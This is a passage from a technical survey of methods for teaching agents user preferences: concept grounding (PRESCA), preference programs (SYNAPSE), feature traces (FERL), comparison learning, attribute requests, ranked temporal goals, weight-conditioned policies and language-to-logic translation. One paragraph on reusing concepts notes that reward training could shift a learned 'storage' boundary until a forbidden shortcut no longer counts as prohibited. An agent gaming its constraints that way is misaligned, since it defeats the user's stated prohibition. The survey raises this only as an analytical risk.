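The system needs to notice when a cheap classifier is too unreliable to use. It keeps an estimate $\epsilon$ of the classifier's success rate, which starts at 1. With probability $\epsilon$, it uses the classifier to find a candidate seed and asks the user whether any of the possible causes is true there. Otherwise, it asks the user to label an example of the intermediate concept directly. After each attempt with the classifier, the estimate changes to

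$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\epsilon_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of all attempts so far that succeeded. If every attempt fails, $\epsilon$ drops to 0.9, then 0.81, and to about 0.35 after ten attempts. By then, roughly two-thirds of the system's choices are for direct labelling. The process ends when the system has enough seeds for the next concept, or when it has enough direct labels to train an accurate replacement for the cheap classifier.

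PRESCA doesn't use automatic labels for the concept in the user's preference, because errors in that classifier would affect how the agent behaves.

### Results with a simulated user

Soni and colleagues tested PRESCA on ten maps of the seven-by-seven ladder world, each with the objects in different places. A program simulated the user and answered every question correctly.

| Known concept | Chain length | Labels | Boxes drawn | Labels without the patch method |
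|---|---|---|---|---|
| *has_broken_ladder* | 1 | 303 | 0 | Same method |
| *has_ladder* | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| *ladder_at_docker* | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every setting, the agent delivered the ladder and stayed out of storage on all ten maps. An agent trained only on the original reward also delivered the ladder on all ten, but always went through storage.

Most of the 303 labels come from the settings, which require 300 labelled examples. The second link adds 78 labels and the third only one, probably because a delivery has a single cause, so the first seeds in the longest chain need no confirmation. Drawing a box takes more effort than answering yes or no, but even if one box counts as five answers, the patch method saves the equivalent of 71 labels for the chain of two and 157 for the chain of three. Soni and colleagues don't compare PRESCA with a system that asks about random states,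 so they don't measure how many labels the causal link itself saves.

The perfect scores come from an easy test. The classifiers work from images, but the agent learned by Q-learning with a table of all states and actions, which is practical only in small worlds. Random exploration also relies on a small world. With the chain of three, the agent has to complete a delivery by chance before the system gets its first seed, which would almost never happen in a large building.

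The causal link also restricts which preferences a user can teach. The user has to know how the environment works, and the thing to avoid must lead to something for which the agent already has a grounding. The storage area qualifies because the broken ladder is inside it, but a carpet in the middle of a room doesn't, because nothing the agent does later depends on having stood on it. Many ordinary preferences about how a task is done also lack such a link, so PRESCA has no efficient way to find examples for them.

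The test covers only a preference for avoiding something, and the agent has to retrain for each new preference, even if the concept is already in the vocabulary. No person took part, so the results don't show how well PRESCA works with a user who makes mistakes or loses interest after a hundred questions.

Soni and colleagues suggest reducing the number of questions through active learning, in which the system requests the labels likely to improve it most. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this for concepts such as the helpfulness and correctness of a response. It learns the concepts from fewer labels and predicts people's preferences no less accurately. A model can also provide labels. *LICORICE* (2024) trains reinforcement learning agents on concepts from few labels, and in some environments these can come from a vision-language model, which takes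 both images and text as input. Such a model might recognise a storage area without the user's help, but it would apply the term's general meaning, which may differ from what the user meant.

### Preferences written as programs

Some preferences need more than one concept. *SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a good place for a taxi to drop someone off. One passenger wants to be near the door and another wants shade, and two passengers who both say "near the door" may mean different distances. The system represents each person's preference as a short program.

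To teach SYNAPSE, the user drives a robot to a suitable place with a joystick and explains the choice, for example by saying that this part of the sidewalk is far from people and cars and isn't in the way. A language model picks out the objects and relations in the explanation. Existing image models can find the objects, so a new object requires no work from the user. The system asks the user to explain a new relation such as "in the way", because people mean different things by it. It then learns the relation as a smaller program of the same kind and adds it to its library.

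The language model then writes the stated preference as a set of if-then rules, leaving the numbers blank. People find these numbers hard to state, so another program chooses the ones that agree with as many demonstrations as possible. For example, if a place two metres from a car was good and a place one metre away was bad, the threshold for "far" must be between one and two metres.

Modak and colleagues tested three such preferences on photographs of a university campus. SYNAPSE learned from 29 demonstrations, while the neural networks it was compared with trained on the full training set, which had 224 images for the emergency-stop task. The table shows how well the predicted good places matched the marked ones in a part of the campus absent from the training data. Each figure is the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

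| Preference | SYNAPSE | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Where to pull over in an emergency | 50% | 30% |
| Where to drop off a taxi passenger | 63% | 34% |
| Where to park | 27% | 22% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, between 63% and 81%, because they also average in the match for the rest of the image, which is easy to get right because most of any photograph is unsuitable. SYNAPSE generalises better than its competitors by either measure, but its parking programs still miss most of what the user marked or include a lot that the user didn't.

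Asking the user questions is an important part of the method. When the language model instead had to guess the meaning of each relation from its name, the main result for emergency stops fell from 76% to 64%.

A user can read a SYNAPSE program and find the rule behind a bad decision, which isn't possible with PRESCA's image classifier. The program only marks places in a camera image, and a separate controller has to move the robot to them. This separation avoids retraining a policy for each preference, but a program for choosing a good parking spot doesn't affect the route to it. SYNAPSE also gives old and new demonstrations equal weight, so it adapts slowly when someone changes their mind.

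### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

With PRESCA and SYNAPSE, the user has to put the missing concept into words. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) presents Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), in which the robot can detect from a person's corrections that a concept is missing. In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup over a table, and its user doesn't want the cup above a laptop.

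The user pushes the arm aside. The system works out the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the known features are height above the table and the angle of the cup, a sideways push accomplishes very little for the effort it takes. FERL's confidence that its features explain the push is

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\|a\|^2 - \|a^*\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the actual push and $a^*$ is the most efficient one. Below a chosen threshold, the system concludes that the user probably cares about something it has no feature for, and it asks for a lesson.

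In the lesson, the user guides the arm from a position where the new feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. Bobu and colleagues call each such movement a feature trace. The system assumes that the feature gets weaker along the trace. By default, it also assumes that the trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, so the user doesn't have to supply any numbers. If a trace starts or ends somewhere in between, the user can give that value as a percentage of the full range. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, which gives $31 \times 30 / 2 = 465$ ordered pairs. A network learns to assign each state a value that fits these orderings, using the same formula that turns comparison labels into a reward function. The learned feature becomes another term in the robot's weighted reward, and the original push now helps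 to set its weight.

An expert could teach simple features, such as distance from the table, with about four traces. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects, was less accurate even with ten. Bobu and colleagues also recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds, who taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were noisier than the expert's, but when the robot was missing only one feature, the resulting reward function was still more accurate than one inferred directly from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When the robot had to learn all its features from these novices, the advantage disappeared. Using the real arm might have helped, since several participants blamed the mouse. The result is still a reason for caution about PRESCA, because its simulated user never gives a wrong answer.

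FERL couldn't simply replace PRESCA in the ladder world. FERL learns quantities that change gradually, like distance from a laptop, whereas the agent is either in the storage area or outside it. Bobu and colleagues expect users to find such sharp constraints cumbersome to teach. FERL also took joint and object coordinates as input rather than images, which Bobu and colleagues leave to future work. Its learned features got worse as the number of inputs grew, because the network picked up accidental correlations.

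### Whether later users can share a concept

PRESCA's labels are easier to justify if more than one person benefits from them. Soni and colleagues argue that the labelling effort is spread across later users, because every learned concept stays in the vocabulary. If ten people want the agent to avoid storage, the 303 labels average about 30 per person, although the first user provides all of them. The other nine still have to wait for the agent to retrain, and the experiments don't include a second user.

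The argument assumes that later users mean the same thing by the word as the first one did. Kambhampati and colleagues think people generally agree on everyday concepts, with some cultural variation. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found much less agreement. They asked 1,799 people which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. When asked again, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people agreed with each other only about half the time. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them, so a later user might see no reason to check a concept that someone else had taught.

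Judging whether a robot is inside a marked area is easier than comparing a finch with a whale, and people would probably disagree only about borderline cases such as the doorway. Sharing a concept between users therefore seems reasonable for *in_storage_area*, but less so for "close" or "in the way". In another experiment with SYNAPSE, ten people taught it how to arrange a dinner table, then rated arrangements made by their own and one another's programs. Each person gave their own program the highest average rating. This result fits SYNAPSE's design, which takes its concepts of objects from general image models and learns relations from the individual user.

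A concept may also need a new grounding when the environment changes. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows this with "left of" in Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform, while in *Seaquest* a diver can be at any height. GRAIL gets a generic version of the concept from a language model and adjusts it during training to increase the agent's reward. An extra term keeps the concept close to the generic version.

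This could save later users from relabelling the same concept in every new environment, but it is risky when the concept is something the agent is supposed to avoid. If the agent gets more reward by going through storage, training for reward could shift the concept's boundary until the shortcut no longer counts as storage. Shindo and colleagues use their concepts to help the agent choose actions, so they don't face this conflict. PRESCA could reuse a concept more safely by showing each new user a few dozen borderline images and collecting more labels only if the user disagrees with the classifier.

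## Preferences stated as attribute levels, rankings and weights

PRESCA and SYNAPSE turn a user's wish into a rule about a concept, such as a penalty for being in storage. Many wishes are about degree, like how softly a robot walks or how much energy it spends on keeping its balance. A user can express such a wish by comparing clips of behaviour or, more directly, by asking for more or less of a quality or setting a weight. Users can also rank whole outcomes, which matters when the agent can't be sure of achieving the best one.

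### Learning a reward from comparison labels

Comparison learning, as described earlier, fits a reward function to a user's choices between pairs of clips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of each answer depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by its numerator makes this visible:

$$P(\sigma_A \succ \sigma_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_A) - R(\sigma_B))}}$$

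Suppose clip A shows the ladder agent fetching the plank and clip B shows it walking through storage. An untrained reward function gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 3, so the predicted chance $P$ of the user choosing A is $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. The user chooses A. The loss for this label is $-\ln P$, or 1.31, and training reduces it by raising A's total and lowering B's. Once A is one unit ahead, $P$ is 0.73 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The size of each adjustment is proportional to $1 - P$, so an unexpected label changes the reward function much more than one the model predicted.

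One label reveals little about why the user chose one clip over the other. The label would be the same whether the user objected to the storage area, the broken ladder or a clumsy turn on the way. It also applies only to the totals, so it doesn't show which steps of the clip mattered. To separate these explanations, the program needs labels for other pairs, such as one with a clip in which the agent enters storage but leaves the broken ladder alone.

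*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews methods in which people compare single actions or states. Comparing actions shows more precisely what a preference is based on, but the user has to foresee where each action would lead. Whole stretches of behaviour are easier to judge, so most methods use them even though the answers are less precise. To get more training examples from the same labels, one method in the review uses the learned reward function to label new pairs whenever its prediction is confident, and randomly crops labelled clips.

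These methods are sensitive to users' mistakes. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark with a simulated user who follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that a factor $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward. With $\beta = 5$, this user picks a clip with one more unit of reward 99% of the time, compared with 73% when $\beta = 1$. The simulated user can also give more weight to the end of a clip and flip some answers at random. The two leading algorithms in the benchmark did well only when the user made no errors.

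Comparison labels are still a good choice when nobody can put the preference into words. Guan and colleagues point out that the benchmark humanoid mentioned earlier learns to run at the specified speed but moves unnaturally. Someone who watches two clips of it can usually pick the more natural one without knowing which joint movements make the difference. Text summaries pose the same problem. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that training on comparisons instead of formula-based scores such as ROUGE gave results that better matched people's judgements of quality.

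### Asking for softer steps

Users can often name the quality they want changed but not define the whole behaviour. Guan and colleagues designed Relative Behavioral Attributes (RBA) for this case. An attribute is a property of a stretch of behaviour that can be stronger or weaker, such as step size or softness of movement. The user watches a clip and asks for more or less of one or more attributes, while the learned reward function covers everything that is hard to describe, such as walking naturally.

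The engineers who build the agent normally teach it the attributes before any user arrives. In the version called RBA-Global, they order a set of clips by each attribute, for instance from hardest to softest walking. A network $f$ then learns to score single states so that the totals reproduce the ordering. The strength of attribute $\alpha$ in a clip $\tau$ is

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, \alpha)$$

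and training uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with "softer" in place of "better".

These scores describe behaviour. To produce behaviour that matches a list of target scores, the system also learns a reward function that takes the list as input. The program creates the labels for this step without human help. It draws three clips, treats the scores of one as the target, and labels whichever of the other two has the closer scores as better. Suppose the target is −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. A clip with scores of −1.0 and 1.8 is 0.54 away and a clip with scores of 0.5 and 2.0 is 2 away, so the program labels the first as better. Guan and colleagues considered using the distance itself as a reward at the end of each run, but such a reward is usually hard for an agent to learn from.

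The user never sees the scores. The system starts in the middle of the range found in the clips and narrows it by binary search. If softness runs from −20 to 20, the target for the first clip is 0. After "softer" the target is 10, after another "softer" it is 15, and after "less soft" it is 12.5. Each answer halves the remaining range, which is 1.25 wide after five answers. But a wrong answer excludes the half that contains the value the user wants, and the procedure Guan and colleagues describe has no step for reopening it.

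RBA-Global needs a fixed list of attributes because its reward function takes a target for each one. RBA-Local avoids this by learning to edit behaviour. Its reward function takes the clip the user has just seen, one attribute and a direction, and gives the highest total reward to behaviour that changes that attribute by a small but noticeable amount and leaves the others unchanged. The engineers supply pairs of clips that differ in this way for training, and the program adds random clips as examples of bad edits.

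Editing makes it easier to add attributes, but the user has to approach the desired behaviour in small steps. Suitable pairs are also harder to collect than an ordered set of clips, and engineers may disagree about how large a change must be to be noticeable.

### How many answers the attributes save

Guan and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated environments with nine attributes. In each environment, they sampled 20 target behaviours that were absent from the training clips. A program stood in for the user, measuring softness, for example, by how fast the feet moved and landed. Each attribute was divided into roughly five to ten levels, and a trial succeeded if the agent's behaviour matched the target's level on every attribute within 500 answers from the program.

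| Environment | Attributes | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Comparison learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | Step size, softness | 100%, 3.8 answers | 95%, 5.5 answers | 100%, 84.6 answers |
| Car changing lanes | Sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind | 95%, 4.0 answers | 70%, 7.1 answers | 100%, 162.3 answers |
| Arm lifting an object | Speed, unsteadiness | 100%, 2.8 answers | 70%, 12.2 answers | 60%, 159.5 answers |
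| Snake | Width of bend, compression, speed | 85%, 4.2 answers | 55%, 6.5 answers | 5%, no average given |

The numbers of answers are averages over successful trials only. In two-legged walking and lane changes, comparison learning was as reliable as RBA-Global but needed about 20 to 40 times as many answers. With the snake, comparison learning reached only one of the 20 targets.

Most of this gap arises because comparison learning starts with no representation of softness or step size and has to infer what the user cares about from the labels, whereas RBA has already learned these attributes from the engineers' clips. The limited information in a yes-or-no label explains only a small part of the gap. Two attributes with ten levels each make 100 possible targets, and seven perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify any of them, but comparison learning used 85 to 162 answers.

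Labelling those clips is therefore part of the human effort the method requires. Guan and colleagues found that RBA-Global needs around 200 labelled clips, with their orderings, to learn two attributes, and RBA-Local around 200 pairs. If each clip counts as one answer, RBA-Global needs fewer answers in total than comparison learning for the walking robot from the third user onward. But ordering 200 clips purely by comparing pairs would take at least 1,245 comparisons per attribute, and RBA-Global would then need fewer answers in total only after about 30 users. The orderings required no human judgements in the experiments, because Guan and colleagues generated the clips and could measure the attributes directly.

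They also tried to find attributes without labels, using a network that compresses clips into a few numbers. The network grouped similar-looking clips but didn't arrange them in any meaningful order.

Both versions fail more often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one case, RBA-Global raised its target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps got no longer and the search was stuck. The strength scores were still accurate there, but the reward function was weak, which has to order clips correctly for practically unlimited combinations of targets. RBA-Local sometimes returned the same behaviour the user had asked it to change. When Guan and colleagues demanded five to ten times more precision, success rates fell to 55–80% for RBA-Global, 25–45% for RBA-Local, and 5–35% for comparison learning.

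Attributes are a poor way to state a prohibition because the method is least dependable at extreme levels. "Stay out of storage" would be a request for the lowest possible level of time spent in storage.

Guan and colleagues mention that a single policy trained to take the attribute scores as input would not need updating after every answer. They chose to learn a reward function instead because it works with more kinds of optimisation, and because earlier results suggest that learning the reward before the policy is more robust.

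### Ranking goals that a user can't fully compare

An attribute adjusts how an agent carries out a task it can already do. In an uncertain environment the agent may also fail, so the user's preferences among the lesser outcomes matter too. The user may be unable to compare some pairs of outcomes. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) let the user write several goals as formulas in a variant of linear temporal logic for finite runs, and rank only the pairs the user can compare.

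In the ladder world, suppose the battery may run out before the agent has finished. The user distinguishes three results:

- a clean delivery, in which the ladder reaches the docker and the agent has stayed out of storage until then;
- a delivery through storage;
- no delivery.

The user prefers a clean delivery to both a delivery through storage and no delivery, but can't say which of those two is better.

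A program turns this ranking into a preference automaton, which sorts its memory states into groups and has arrows from worse groups to better ones. An ordinary automaton for a formula instead marks some memory states as successful. The program first builds an automaton for each formula and runs them side by side. For each combined state, it finds the goals that a run stopping there would have satisfied and keeps the highest-ranked of them. It then groups states with the same result. The ladder example needs four memory states. Two of them, for an undelivered ladder with and without a visit to storage, belong to the "no delivery" group. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, required the user to supply the automaton.

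Keeping only the highest-ranked goals might surprise users. If someone ranks visiting A above visiting B, a run that visits both counts as no better than a run that visits only A. A user who wants both has to list "both" as a separate goal and rank it above A.

Rahmani and colleagues then use the ranking of results to rank policies, each of which can lead to different results with different probabilities. For each group of results, they compare the policies' probabilities of ending in that group or any group ranked above it. One policy dominates another if its probability is at least as high in every such comparison and higher in at least one. The table applies this to three policies with invented probabilities.

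| Policy | Clean | Through storage | None | Clean | Clean or through storage | Clean or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Plank first, shortcut if the battery runs low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut most of the time | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The policies are compared on the last three columns. Taking the shortcut only when the battery runs low dominates taking it most of the time, since it is better in two columns and equal in the third. Neither of the first two policies dominates the other, because the plank-only agent never makes a delivery through storage but fails to deliver more often. The user has not said whether delivering through storage or failing to deliver is worse.

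Order theory offers other ways of choosing the sets. Rahmani and colleagues use three, which agree in the ladder example but can disagree when there are more goals. A stricter version compares more sets, so fewer policies dominate others and more remain as candidates.

Finding a policy that no other policy dominates is then a problem with several objectives, each of which is the probability of ending in one of the sets. The planner adds the automaton's memory to the state of the environment. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on one. These policies form the Pareto front. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy in this enlarged problem is undominated under the user's ranking, so existing multi-objective solvers can find undominated policies.

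A complete Pareto front is usually too large to compute, so weights are picked for the objectives and the best weighted sum is found instead. In the ladder example with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, a clean delivery belongs to all three sets and is worth $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$. A delivery through storage is worth $w_2$, and no delivery is worth $w_3$. The plank-only agent scores higher if $w_3$ is larger than $w_2$, and the agent that may take the shortcut scores higher if $w_2$ is larger. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes the comparison that the user declined to make. A more faithful system would show the user several undominated policies and let them choose.

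The same thing happens in Rahmani and colleagues' own test, where a small flying robot pollinates a garden on a battery that lasts 12 steps. Rain prevents pollination, and the robot has to hide when a bird enters its cell. The owner most wants the robot to pollinate the tulips and then another kind of flower. Below that, he ranks pollinating only the tulips and pollinating two kinds of flowers starting with daisies or orchids, and he treats these two results as incomparable. He ranks all other results last.

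| Result | Reliable movement | Unreliable movement |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips, then another kind | 24.1% | 0.8% |
| Two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids | 5.3% | 82.1% |
| Tulips alone | 69.9% | 12.0% |
| Anything less | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Both columns use equal weights. The best result takes at least 12 steps, so even with reliable movement no choice of weights brought its probability above 25%. It still makes sense for the robot to try for it, because a robot that runs out of time on the way has often already pollinated the tulips. When each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time, that plan becomes too risky and the robot goes to the other flowers instead. It has then switched between two results that the owner's ranking treats as incomparable, although neither the ranking nor the weights have changed.

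Rahmani and colleagues computed policies for 1,000 random sets of weights and confirmed that no policy dominated another. Their planner requires every transition probability in advance, and it must solve the problem again whenever the weights change.

### Policies that take weights as input

A policy can instead take the weights as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal. The environment returns a list of rewards $\mathbf{r}_t$, one for each objective, and the user supplies a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that add up to 1. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$ and the reward to maximise as $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}_t$. The program repeatedly draws new weights during training, so a single network learns to act well under many different weights. At run time, the user can change the weights to change the behaviour without further training.

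An engineer could also train a separate policy for each set of weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) objects that each policy would have to learn similar behaviour, and that training many at once may take more computing power than is available.

The traffic-light controller in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) uses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to choose between actions. Its network, trained for 500,000 steps at each intersection, estimates a list of returns $Q(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each action, one per objective, and the controller takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}^\top Q$. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the objectives are short waits for buses and short waits for cars. Holding the green light for an approaching bus has estimated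 returns of (4, −3), and switching has (−1, 2). With weights of 0.7 for buses and 0.3 for cars, holding scores 1.9 and switching scores −0.1, so the light stays green. With the weights reversed, holding scores −0.9 and switching scores 1.1, so the light changes.

The successor features described earlier also let an agent respond to new weights at once, and the version by Borsa and colleagues that takes the weights as input is close to a weight-conditioned policy. In practice, a weight-conditioned policy's weights apply to a few objectives that engineers write and users can understand, such as energy use, whereas a behavioural foundation model's weights apply to features that usually have no names.

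Training with random weights doesn't guarantee that the policy learns from all of them. Hindsight relabelling, which greatly helps goal-conditioned policies, can do harm here. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated one-legged hopper that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling replaces every set of weights requested during the episode with the narrow trade-off the hopper achieved, so the policy practises hardly any of the trade-offs users might ask for.

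### Weights on a walking robot

*PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains weight-conditioned policies for the Unitree G1, the humanoid robot that BFM-Zero also controls. One policy walks, trading off long strides against resistance to pushes. Another gets up from the floor, trading off low energy use against resistance to pushes.

Only these competing objectives have weights. The rewards for the task itself, such as those for getting up, always count in full, so a user who puts all the weight on saving energy still gets a robot that tries to stand. In the formula for training, each $\hat{A}$ is an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

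$$\hat{A} = \lambda_1 \hat{A}_1 + \lambda_2 \hat{A}_2 + \hat{A}_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the user's weights, and a separate network estimates the return for each part. Several systems in this field also separate task reward from manner reward, but here the user can adjust the manner part.

Li and colleagues found that adding the weights to the robot's other inputs is often not enough, because small changes in priority can call for different movements. Their policy contains five smaller networks, spaced evenly along a scale from one objective to the other. The user's weights determine a bell-shaped curve over this scale, and its height at each network's position sets how much that network contributes to the movement. Compared with a standard learned mixing rule, this method widened the range of trade-offs the policy achieved, slightly for getting up and more clearly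 for walking.

The getting-up policy was run in simulation, in 1,000 parallel environments for each of five settings. It was compared with HoST, an earlier method with fixed weights, which was given the same reward for human-like movement.

| Weight on energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Average energy use | Shift after a mild push | Still standing after a strong push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 J | 1.82 m | 62% |
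| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 1.73 m | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 J | 1.62 m | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 1.12 m | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 J | 0.75 m | 97% |
| HoST | (fixed) | 550 J | 1.69 m | 69% |

Each shift in preference towards resisting pushes increases both energy use and stability, as a user would hope. The walking policy responds in the same way. When all the weight moves from stability to stride, its average stride increases from 0.42 to 0.79 metres and its deviation from the intended path increases from 0.23 to 0.85 metres.

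In the table above, only the even split beats HoST on energy, shift and standing rate together, though it uses slightly more joint torque. It is also the only setting that beats the fixed walking policy on both stride and deviation. These results don't fully support Li and colleagues' claim that several of their settings beat the fixed policies on both objectives. The stronger argument for the method is that one policy can make all these trade-offs and, according to Li and colleagues, performs about as well at each as a policy trained for that trade-off alone.

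Equal changes in weight don't produce equal changes in behaviour. Moving a quarter of the weight from energy to stability raises the standing rate by 16 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 5 at the end. A user who wants the robot to stay up nine times out of ten can't work out the right weight without a table like this one, whereas an RBA user keeps asking for more until the behaviour looks right. Weighted sums can also miss compromises, such as the coffee route, which was not selected at any weight. The section on testing discusses whether changing a weight reliably changes behaviour as the user intended.

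Users can change the weights while the robot is moving. In one simulated run, Li and colleagues switched abruptly from one extreme setting to the other mid-task, and the robot continued without falling. On the physical G1, they demonstrated the extreme settings of both of their policies but gave no success rates. *AMOR* (2025) applies weight-conditioned policies to animated characters and robots that imitate recorded motions, and trains a second policy to adjust the weights from moment to moment.

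PCHC handles only two objectives at a time because its mixing curve runs along a single line between them. Like every weight-conditioned policy, it also limits users to weighing objectives that someone defined before training. For example, a user who can weigh only stride and stability cannot ask the robot for quieter footsteps.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns the list of rewards from comparison labels, so an engineer does not have to write a formula for each objective. It then trains a weight-conditioned policy on the learned rewards. The paper proves that optimising these rewards leads to the best policy if they match the teacher's preferences perfectly, but real labels contain errors, so the match will only be approximate.

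## Requests in ordinary language to a policy that is not retrained

A user who sets a weight or writes a formula has to learn how a particular system takes requests. Typing a sentence is easier, but a program then has to work out what the sentence means in the agent's environment, and it can get this wrong. If the policy's parameters stay fixed, there are three main ways to turn the sentence into behaviour. A program can translate it into a formula, convert it into a task vector, or pass it directly to a policy trained on language and images together. These methods differ in where a misunderstanding can arise and in how likely the user is to notice it before the agent acts.

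### From a sentence to a formula

"Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" is the running example of Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. In linear temporal logic, it becomes

$$\mathsf{F}\,\textit{street\_5} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{parking\_lot\_2}$$

Many recent translators have a large language model write the formula symbol by symbol. Schön and colleagues instead use a much smaller model that only selects answers to fixed questions. Four questions are enough here: whether there is a place to visit, which place it is, whether there is a place to avoid, and which place that is. A program assembles the formula from the answers, so the formula is always grammatical. A second version handles nested instructions, such as one that bars the robot from parking lot 2 after every visit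 to street 5 until it has been to house 4. This version fills in the formula from the outermost operator inwards, so a wrong choice of an outer operator affects everything inside it.

A grammatical formula can still mean something the user didn't intend. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if the runs that satisfy it are exactly those that satisfy the intended formula. They can check this on a dataset, where the intended formula is known, but not when a user types a new sentence. Their system also has to work without asking the user for clarification.

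Translating the logic of a request is often easier than identifying what its phrases refer to. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps. A program first replaces the phrases that describe conditions with placeholders, so "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2". It then translates this into a formula and links each placeholder to a condition in the environment. English and colleagues call the last step grounding, although the agent still needs a separate function to detect the condition in its input. They found that existing systems handle the placeholders and the logic reliably but struggle with the links. In one of their warehouse examples, "the long chair" refers to an object listed as a bench, so a translator that links the phrase to an ordinary chair produces a logically correct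 formula about the wrong object.

People can at least check the formula before the agent moves. In *T3 Planner* (2025), annotators familiar with formal methods check the formulas that a language model writes. Most users lack that training, and even an expert can miss an error. In an example from *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025), a robot must call a support robot right after every visit to line 1 and at no other time. The resulting formula is $\mathsf{G}(l \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}\,c)$, where $l$ means the robot is at line 1, $c$ means it is calling, and $\leftrightarrow$ means "exactly when". Its flaws are easy to miss. The formula allows a call at the very first step, before any visit, and it requires three calls if the robot stays at line 1 for three steps.

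Example runs might be easier for users to check. English and colleagues supply one run that satisfies each formula in their benchmark and one that violates it. They suggest that systems could use such runs to grade their own translations. A system could also show the runs to the user. Someone who can't read logic could still object if a run that starts with a call were marked as allowed.

Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, avoid having to link words to the environment by letting users define their own vocabulary of behaviours. The user picks out interesting states in videos of the agent and labels about 400 examples of each, and the system trains a policy to reach them. In a spacecraft-landing game, defining four behaviours took about an hour. The user then combined them in eight demonstrations, which were enough to train a policy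 that landed successfully over 90% of the time. However, the system needs new training for every behaviour.

### From a sentence to a task vector

Behavioural foundation models such as BFM-Zero take a task vector as input, but no user could write one by hand. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) computes this vector from a sentence in three steps, called imagine, project and imitate.

First, a video generator produces a short clip of the behaviour that the sentence describes. The clip may show poses that the agent can't reach, so the system replaces each frame with the most similar image from the agent's stored experience. It compares several consecutive frames at a time, because a single image doesn't show how fast something is moving. Finally, it averages the model's features over the matched states to get the task vector.

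The average follows from the formula for task vectors given earlier. Let $\rho(s)$ be the share of the stored data in state $s$ and $\rho^E(s)$ its share of the matched frames. The reward $\rho^E(s)/\rho(s)$ is high for states that are more common in the clip than in the data. With this reward and the backward features $B$, the task vector is

$$z = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,B(s) = \sum_s \rho^E(s)\,B(s)$$

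An average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so "lie down, then wave" and "wave, then lie down" would give the same vector if their clips contained the same states. Prohibitions also get lost, because a state that never appears in the clip has a reward of zero whether the user forbade it or didn't mention it.

Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 instructions, such as "walk like a human" and "do lunges", on four simulated bodies. They ran each instruction five times and had the language model GPT-4o compare the behaviour with that of a simple baseline policy. GPT-4o preferred RLZero to the baseline in 83.2% of the comparisons, and GenRL, a method that trains a new policy for every instruction, in 76.8%. The difference was only eight comparisons out of 125, but GenRL needed three to five hours per instruction and RLZero about 25 seconds. Both percentages are win rates against a weak baseline,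 so they don't measure how often either method succeeded.

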